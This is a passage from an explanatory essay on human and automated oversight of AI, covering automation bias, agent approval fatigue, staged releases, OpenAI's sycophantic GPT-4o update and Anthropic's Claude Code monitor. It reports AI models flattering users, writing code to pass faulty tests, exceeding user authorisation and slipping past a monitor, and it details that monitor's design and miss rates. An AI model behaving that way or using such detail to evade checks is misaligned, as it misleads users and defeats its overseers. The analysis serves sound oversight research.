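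When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were, on average, 1.38 points from the fair one. For teachers who thought it came from an AI, the average distance was 1.58 points. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

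A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. Teachers therefore removed only about half of the error in the harsh case, whoever they thought had made it, and somewhat less in the generous case. They did no better even though they had the correct answers marked in front of them and little time pressure. Some may have valued the work differently, but the results suggest that any proposed answer is hard to ignore, and that an AI label sometimes slightly increases its influence.

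Goulas and colleagues think that teachers accepted the harsh marks because they saw the AI as competent. This explanation is less convincing than the main result. The teachers gave their opinions of the grader after choosing a mark, and in both versions of the exercise they rated the supposed human colleague as more able than the AI.

Supervisors can also trust a machine too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy. The same people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical might therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

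### Are people and AI better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two in combination. On average, the combinations did better than people alone. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23).

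Combinations of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, perhaps because people who know a subject can also tell when to take advice. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. Combinations also did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

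Later work only partly fits the pattern in the meta-analysis. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams checked whether published social-science results could be reproduced. People did this better than the AI, so based on the meta-analysis we would expect a gain from combining them, but the assisted teams did no better than teams without AI. Schlicker's first block, where the AI was better than the participants, fits the pattern well.

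The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved enormously since then. If the pattern holds, there are now many more tasks in which adding a person lowers average accuracy. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

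*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct answers. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 7.7%, but if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises it to about 3.5%. To lower the error rate in the second case, the reviewer would have to overturn no more than about one correct answer in 200. The share of errors the reviewer catches, *c*, is also likely to fall as the AI improves, for the reason Bainbridge gave.

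A reviewer who adds more errors than they prevent may still be worth keeping. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer of the better AI prevents 50 errors and adds about 297. If the 50 are missed cancers and the 297 are unnecessary follow-up tests, the hospital will probably want to keep the reviewer. Nearly all these experiments measure average accuracy, but the main purpose of supervision is often to prevent the few errors that do the most harm.

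One way to improve the balance is to let the AI decide the cases it handles reliably and send only the others to people. Agarwal and colleagues study how to design such a division. It depends on being able to identify the cases the AI handles reliably, and Rabanser and colleagues' tests showed that an AI model's confidence is not always a good guide to which those are.

### Does using AI make supervisors worse?

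Deskilling is the loss of a skill by people who let a machine do the work. Bainbridge feared that it would leave later generations of operators unable to take over, and a study of colonoscopy in Poland seems to show it happening to experienced doctors.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 doctors at four centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. The doctors used the AI in only some examinations. The researchers looked at the examinations without it, and counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

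Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the AI during those months, so something else may have changed. The centres carried out 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those that used it. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the extra patients may have been healthier. One reason to suspect this is that the examinations with AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than doctors achieved before the AI was introduced, although randomised trials generally find that AI increases detection. Knowable Magazine mentions an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones.

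The study is therefore a good reason to look for deskilling, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts. A better study would randomly choose when each doctor started using the AI and regularly test all of them without it. Even if doctors did lose skill, the AI would still be worth using if it were nearly always available and found more growths. The loss would matter when the AI was absent or wrong, which is when the hospital relies on the doctor.

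### Approving what an agent does

When a colonoscopy AI marks a spot on a screen, the doctor can look at it, but AI agents give their supervisors much more to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a user who has to approve permissions, follow a plan with many steps, read long logs and foresee what might go wrong, all while trying to get a job done. After enough requests, people stop reading what they approve. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user gets about one harmful request per working week, along with 999 that would have been safe to approve unread.

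Approval also doesn't help if the person can't see where the error is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an agent's overall plan and so can't catch a mistake in the details of a single command. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced programmers assume both that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. A reviewer who made the second assumption would have accepted the code that agents in Vaid's experiments wrote to satisfy a faulty test.

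But supervisors do more than check finished work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers anticipate an agent's likely mistakes and configure it to avoid them, revise its plans before it starts, and suggest parts of the solution. An experiment that only asks people whether they accept a finished answer leaves out this kind of supervision, which may well be more effective.

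Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI weakens the attention and expertise that supervision requires. They add that this could also make the AI worse, because developers train models partly on signs of users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward models for confident summaries that discourage a closer look. Each step is plausible, but nobody has yet shown the whole cycle in a deployed agent, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop. Their evidence that users' abilities decline is also mixed. It includes self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how many errors a supervisor catches.

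### When oversight becomes an excuse

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. These policies allow governments to use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person has some control over the result. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and suppliers blame the junior employee who approved the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. Her examples include Air France 447.

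Suppose Australia's welfare department had hired clerks to approve every Robodebt demand. At five minutes for each of the 433,000 people affected, about 20 clerks could have done the work in a year. They would have found nothing wrong with the program's arithmetic, and ministers could have defended the unlawful scheme by pointing out that a person had reviewed every case.

Green would let governments keep using both algorithms and human oversight, under stricter conditions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed supervisors can do their job. The public would then need the chance to review and approve the case. An algorithm that violates basic rights would be rejected even if someone supervised it.

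Officials make mistakes and have prejudices too. If an agency must prove that its algorithm and supervisors work, but not that its present staff do, it may keep a worse system because the existing one needs no approval. Green acknowledges research in which algorithms predicted some outcomes more accurately and fairly than public servants. His proposal would be fairer if the agency had to measure both on the same cases. Public approval wouldn't guarantee a good system either, since a popular government might well have won a vote for recovering welfare debts. But if the agency had been required to publish evidence about Robodebt, it would have found it difficult to leave out its own lawyers' advice.

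The need for oversight doesn't show that oversight works, though some people argue as if it did. An AI agent's ability to delete a database is a good reason to want a reliable supervisor, but it doesn't make the available supervisor any more reliable. Supervisors' poor results also don't prove that people are dispensable, though some on the other side of the debate conclude that they do. In the last block of Schlicker's experiment, the AI got every recording wrong and the participants got 58% right, so without the participants there would have been no correct answers.

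An organisation needs to compare the system with its supervisor, the system alone, and the work without the system. The experiments suggest that the ranking of these three will vary from task to task. A supervisor who catches half of the errors may be well worth having, as long as nobody uses that supervisor as a reason to leave a known fault unfixed.

### Designing for the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the evidence by asking developers and employers to give the supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's capability. Some of their proposals reduce the number of decisions supervisors have to make. Developers can specify which actions an agent may take alone, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related changes so that the user can review them together. Other proposals preserve people's abilities through breaks, rotation between tasks and regular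 work without AI. They also want organisations to choose supervisors who don't benefit from approving the output, and to stop rewarding supervisors for volume.

Duke Health's *Comment* on medical AI sets out four similar conditions. A clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output, have authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. The copilots of Air France 447 had full authority and could move the controls, but they didn't know what had failed and didn't have time to work it out.

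Such measures do not always work. One proposal is to have users record their own view before they see the agent's, but Schlicker and colleagues tried roughly this without success. In earlier experiments, Buçinca and colleagues found that techniques of this kind can reduce overreliance, so the effect may depend on the task or on how confident people are in themselves. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the systems that protect them best. Each measure therefore needs to be tested in the setting where people will use it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how many errors supervisors detect, how well and how quickly they intervene, how heavy their mental load is, and whether the situation recovers.

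Planting known errors is a direct way to do this. If an employer inserts 40 errors over a month and the reviewer catches 22, the employer has an estimate of *c*, and a sharp fall can prompt a rest or more training. The planted errors also give the reviewer something to find. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers can avoid most of that problem by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and revealing which ones soon afterwards. The estimate still covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also recognise that this sort of monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

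Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better technology will make all this unnecessary. They argue that clearer explanations won't be enough, because tired people don't read them and a wrong explanation can mislead. They also reject the idea that better-aligned models won't need supervision, because nobody has demonstrated such models and users with different needs will always disagree about some results. They are a little too pessimistic about explanations. The traffic light helped doctors because it was short, and a plain message about conflicting airspeed readings might have helped two frightened pilots. Bainbridge expected that solving the operator's problems would take even more technical ingenuity than automating the process had.

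Proper review also takes time and money, which are usually what the buyer hoped to save. If an AI saves a caseworker ten minutes on each file and a proper review takes eight, the employer gains two minutes. A hurried 30-second review gains nine and a half minutes, and the accounts don't show the difference in quality until something goes wrong.

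## What do monitoring and correction after release achieve?

A company can release a system to a few people, watch what happens, and withdraw it if something goes wrong, even if engineers can't foresee every effect and supervisors can't catch every error. This takes much less foresight, but somebody has to notice the harm while the company can still undo it.

Suppose an update harms one user in a million each day. The company notices the problem once 50 cases have come to light, and then needs two days to withdraw the update. With 500 million daily users, there are 500 new cases a day, so the company notices within hours, but another 1,000 people are harmed before the update is withdrawn. If the company had first released the update to 1% of its users, there would have been five cases a day. It would have taken ten days to notice the problem, and only ten more people would have been harmed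 after that. The table gives the total number of cases for each release, and the totals if each case takes 30 days to come to light.

| First release | Cases come to light at once | Cases come to light after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,050 | 16,050 |
| 1% of users | 60 | 210 |

Starting small prevents the most harm when the harm is slow to appear, provided the company waits. In the slow example, it would have to wait 40 days before expanding, and expanding after a week would lose most of the benefit. Companies also don't hear about every case of harm. If users report only one case in 100, there will be about 5,000 cases before the company knows of 50, however small the first group is.

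### Collingridge's dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, calls this a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it.

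Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions with a low control cost, his term for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He also favoured choices that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and remedy a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly. That usually means using many small units instead of a few large ones, and several options instead of one, which sacrifices economies of scale. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, which took a long time to build and tied up a great deal of money.

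He also noticed that acting on a mistaken forecast can make it look correct. When electricity planners expect demand to grow, they build extra power stations as a precaution, and consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. As with the bank whose default predictions raised defaults, comparing the forecast with the outcome would not reveal the mistake.

Software seems well suited to Collingridge's advice. A company can keep the old version and restore it within hours, and Waymo's recalls updated thousands of cars without bringing them to a garage. But Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not say how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people any influence. A company hears mostly from its users, so it may not hear from the residents of a street that its navigation app has filled with cars.

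### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) describes reports that it uncritically praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

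OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fuller account. Late in training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

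The company had checked the update before release:

- Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

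OpenAI went with the good numbers despite the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same proxy that OpenAI had just trained the model to satisfy. A trial with ten times as many users would have measured approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that some of that approval was for flattery. The testers' impressions were vague but valuable, because they came from a different source. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), noted that the company's published specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore correctly specified what it wanted, but had not tested for it.

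Staff watched how people used the update over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

Collingridge's dilemma barely applied here, because the effects appeared before anyone depended on the update and the old version was ready to use. Flattery is also easy to recognise in a single conversation, and users could post examples online. A change that did harm only over months of conversation would have been much harder to spot. Restoring the old model also didn't undo what people had done in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the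 rollback on Monday could not restore a job that someone might have quit that weekend with the model's encouragement.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let behaviour problems block a release even if the other results looked good. It also planned to give expert testers more weight, let some users opt in to an early trial, and announce even small updates. Testing for sycophancy will help catch it, but OpenAI accepted that its tests would not catch everything. It had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and testers can't easily prepare for a use that has only just become common.

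### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval for every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

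Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in when needed instead of approving each step. This is plausible and would avoid some of the fatigue of hundreds of approvals, but the evidence is fairly weak. The Decoder reads the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and even they let about 91% of turns run without interruption. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

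Users also interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Counting interruptions also leaves out the errors that nobody stopped, which matter most for judging supervision.

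Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This reduces the burden on the user, although the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls from other companies that use its models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, for example an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of containing at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can undo most edits, while an agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action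 every time it sends a reply.

About 73% of the calls appeared to have some human involvement, but this figure is probably too high. Claude classified all the calls, and Anthropic's staff found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It judged each call without seeing the full sequence of actions, and often could not tell real actions from tests. The data also come from one company's customers between late 2025 and early 2026, so they are weak evidence about the stronger agents released since. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), although complex tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong.

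Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can step in when it matters, rather than require them to approve every action an agent takes. The company sells agents and would lose business if each action needed approval, but the experiments on human reviewers give its view some independent support.

### Fruit flies and flawed methods

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, examines what a supervisor has to notice, which statistics on interruptions can't show. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent before it starts.

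In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its answer was close enough to pass the automatic check, but when the scientists audited its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. Suppose three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, and the middle fly's speed is also 10. If the next three move at 4, 13 and 16, the average is 11, but the middle fly's speed is 13. Someone who checked only the first answer would have missed the error in the method.

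Auditing every step of an agent's work takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Asking an agent to explain its work is quicker, but the explanation may be wrong.

The lead researcher favoured a simple graph for monitoring. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a graph of their positions should show two lines moving in opposite directions. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. But the graph doesn't reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs, and the graph still looks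 reasonable. This case shows what a useful warning sign might look like, but it doesn't show whether people can monitor an agent live, because the scientists did not watch the agents continuously.

The scientists steering the agent disagreed about how much of the method to include in their instructions. The agent did slightly worse with brief instructions. Detailed instructions made it more expensive to run, and the project's supervisor worried that they could "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test. Outside a test, a user might willingly supply the solution, but would then have done much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

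Passi and Singh conclude that supervisors need knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. They say developers mostly provide ways to intervene, and that a pause button is not much use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Wiener made the same point about off-switches in 1960. Passi and Singh also expect better agents to fail less often but never to stop failing. Their cases illustrate this view but do not prove it, because they come from one laboratory and do not show how often such failures occur.

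### Incident databases and near misses

When organisations share what went wrong, others can correct the same fault before they suffer from it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, relies largely on news stories and submissions from the public, so it can include a failure only if somebody noticed it, recognised that an AI was involved and reported it. Most of the patients whom the health-care algorithm passed over did not know that software had scored them, so they could not have reported the failure. Errors that a company caught before they did any damage are also unlikely to appear in the database.

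Aviation learned the value of such near misses from the Trans World Airlines crash of December 1974, which led to mandatory terrain warnings. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach Trans World. In 1976 the American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which accepts confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA runs the system and removes the names. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

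Like counts of AI incidents, these reports can't show how common a problem is, but they can reveal a hazard before anyone dies from it. Pilots have a reason to be candid because the agency that collects the reports doesn't punish pilots. A similar system for AI would have the advantage that agents' actions already leave detailed logs. But companies might worry about lawsuits or helping competitors, so they would need some protection too.

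### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some monitoring of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used for hiring or deciding on welfare benefits, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must also keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform in use.

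Latham & Watkins, a law firm, explains that providers must report serious incidents to a national authority, which can lead to an investigation and corrective measures. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most widespread or disruptive incidents.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July and amended the Act just before many of these rules were due to apply.

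| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Formally unchanged |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list the articles on monitoring and incident reports among the exceptions to the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so they should apply from then. But those articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is hard to see how an authority could enforce the duties before then. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the guidance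 on incident reports as a draft.

Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments mostly postponed the problem instead of fixing it. The delay is also bad for people who want stricter or better rules, because the reports that would show which duties are worth keeping will start later.

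When the reports arrive, they will leave out most near misses. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of reporting. Yet the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that might have led to harm, but the final law does not. The United crew's escape in 1974 would not have been reportable under a rule like this.

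The definition of AI leaves another gap. The Act covers AI systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but Robodebt's program would probably not have counted as AI because it only applied rules that people had written.

### When correction comes too late

Boeing corrected MCAS after 346 people had died. The correction helped later passengers, but learning from mistakes is an acceptable policy only if the first mistakes are small. Some releases also can't be reversed. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and the company can't get the copies back.

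Withdrawing faulty software quickly may not repair the damage it has done. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A staged release would probably have limited the damage, since the crashes were immediate and obvious.

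Slow and widespread harm is harder to notice. Suppose an AI companion raises its users' risk of depression over a year from 5% to 5.5%. Among 10 million users, that is 50,000 extra cases, but no individual case looks unusual. Researchers would need to follow about 31,000 users and 31,000 similar non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If nearly everyone already uses the product, they may not find a comparison group. A company can create one by choosing its first users at random and making the others wait a year, but few companies would want to delay that long.

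*Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies several kinds of risk that have been hard to manage, including those that depend heavily on how people and politics respond to an innovation, those from broad, weakly defined capabilities, and those from newly discovered ways of causing harm. General-purpose AI can involve all of these at once, which makes it hard to decide what to measure.

Finally, people may depend on a system too much to give it up. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in a day, but when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected to losing a familiar product that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A hospital that switched off a diagnostic AI might have to send patients away if it no longer employed enough doctors to do the work. To follow Collingridge's advice to keep options open, the hospital would have to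 keep employing and training those doctors even while the AI worked well.

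## Can machines take over the supervision?

An automated monitor is software that checks another system's actions and can block them or call a person. It does not get bored and can check commands at any hour. In Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, a person previously approved each action. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated monitor, itself an AI model, the default instead. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started with the monitor on, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

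### How the monitor decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version. Routine actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For most others, the monitor first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the monitor reasons at more length and may still allow the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the result. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to take over.

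| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in the work of Anthropic's employees. The second comes from only 52 real occasions when Claude went beyond what a user wanted, so the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

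In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not given it permission to overwrite the history of the shared code.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

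The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The monitor blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The monitor's rate did not change with session length.

Bainbridge would have expected the decline, since the testers were watching for something that almost never happened. The decline may look steeper than it was, because testers who click through prompts without reading them also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Ordinary users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But people also seem to think harder about plans, which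 come up less often and describe what the agent is going to do in words they can follow.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor.

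### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents work for hours without stopping. Among business customers, those who use the monitor complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also worked in an environment Anthropic had set up, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. Programmers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. To match the monitor, programmers protecting their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and ownership seems unlikely to make that much difference after 50 prompts.

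The result also depends on the commands, which were meant to be clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version of the monitor on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate.

The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody randomly assigned users to a mode. People who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 monitored ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the monitor had prevented nothing.

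Outside firms also tested the monitor, though at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the monitor on. This result is mostly due to the models themselves, because fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against recent Claude models without the monitor.

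Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with its recent finding that people review commands badly, because the study measured people who face a stream of mostly harmless prompts. The study doesn't show how well engineers review a single important change.

A monitor could even improve human review. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands a week and one is dangerous. If the monitor blocks 0.4% of the harmless commands and 89% of the dangerous ones, it blocks about five commands a week, and nearly one in five of those is dangerous. Someone who reviewed only the blocked commands would have good reason to pay attention, but would never see the 11% of dangerous commands that the monitor let through.

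### When two checks miss the same errors

A company could keep both the monitor and the human reviewer, hoping that each will catch what the other misses. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous commands. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 10% × 10% = 1% of those commands.

Suppose that 5% of dangerous commands are of a kind that neither check can recognise. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining commands. The share that both miss is 5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3%, which is about 5.3%. This is about five times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates, and adding more checks of the same kind hardly reduces it.

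| Number of checks | Missed by all, if misses are unrelated | Missed by all, if 5% of commands get past every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

More generally, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates and *ρ* the correlation between the misses. The share of dangerous commands that gets past both checks is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

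With no correlation, only the product remains. In the example with the 5% blind spot, *ρ* is about 0.47.

Anthropic's counts allow the same calculation for real people and a real monitor. The monitor missed 116 commands. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of these commands, or about 16, but they caught six. Some commands were probably hard for both to detect. The correlation is small, at about 0.09, so the testers added little mainly because they caught few commands overall. Using both checks would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4% and required a person to answer every prompt.

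Engineers learned about shared errors long before AI agents existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether an imaginary defence system should launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million test cases. The programs were reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as we would expect if their failures were unrelated.

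The programmers made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, even though they had not copied from each other. Several assumed, for example, that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same answer as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. On Knight and Leveson's figures, a majority vote among three of the programs would fail about 19 times less often than a single program did on average. If the failures had been unrelated, the improvement would have been several hundredfold, so an engineer who simply multiplied the failure rates would have badly overestimated the safety of the system.

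### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

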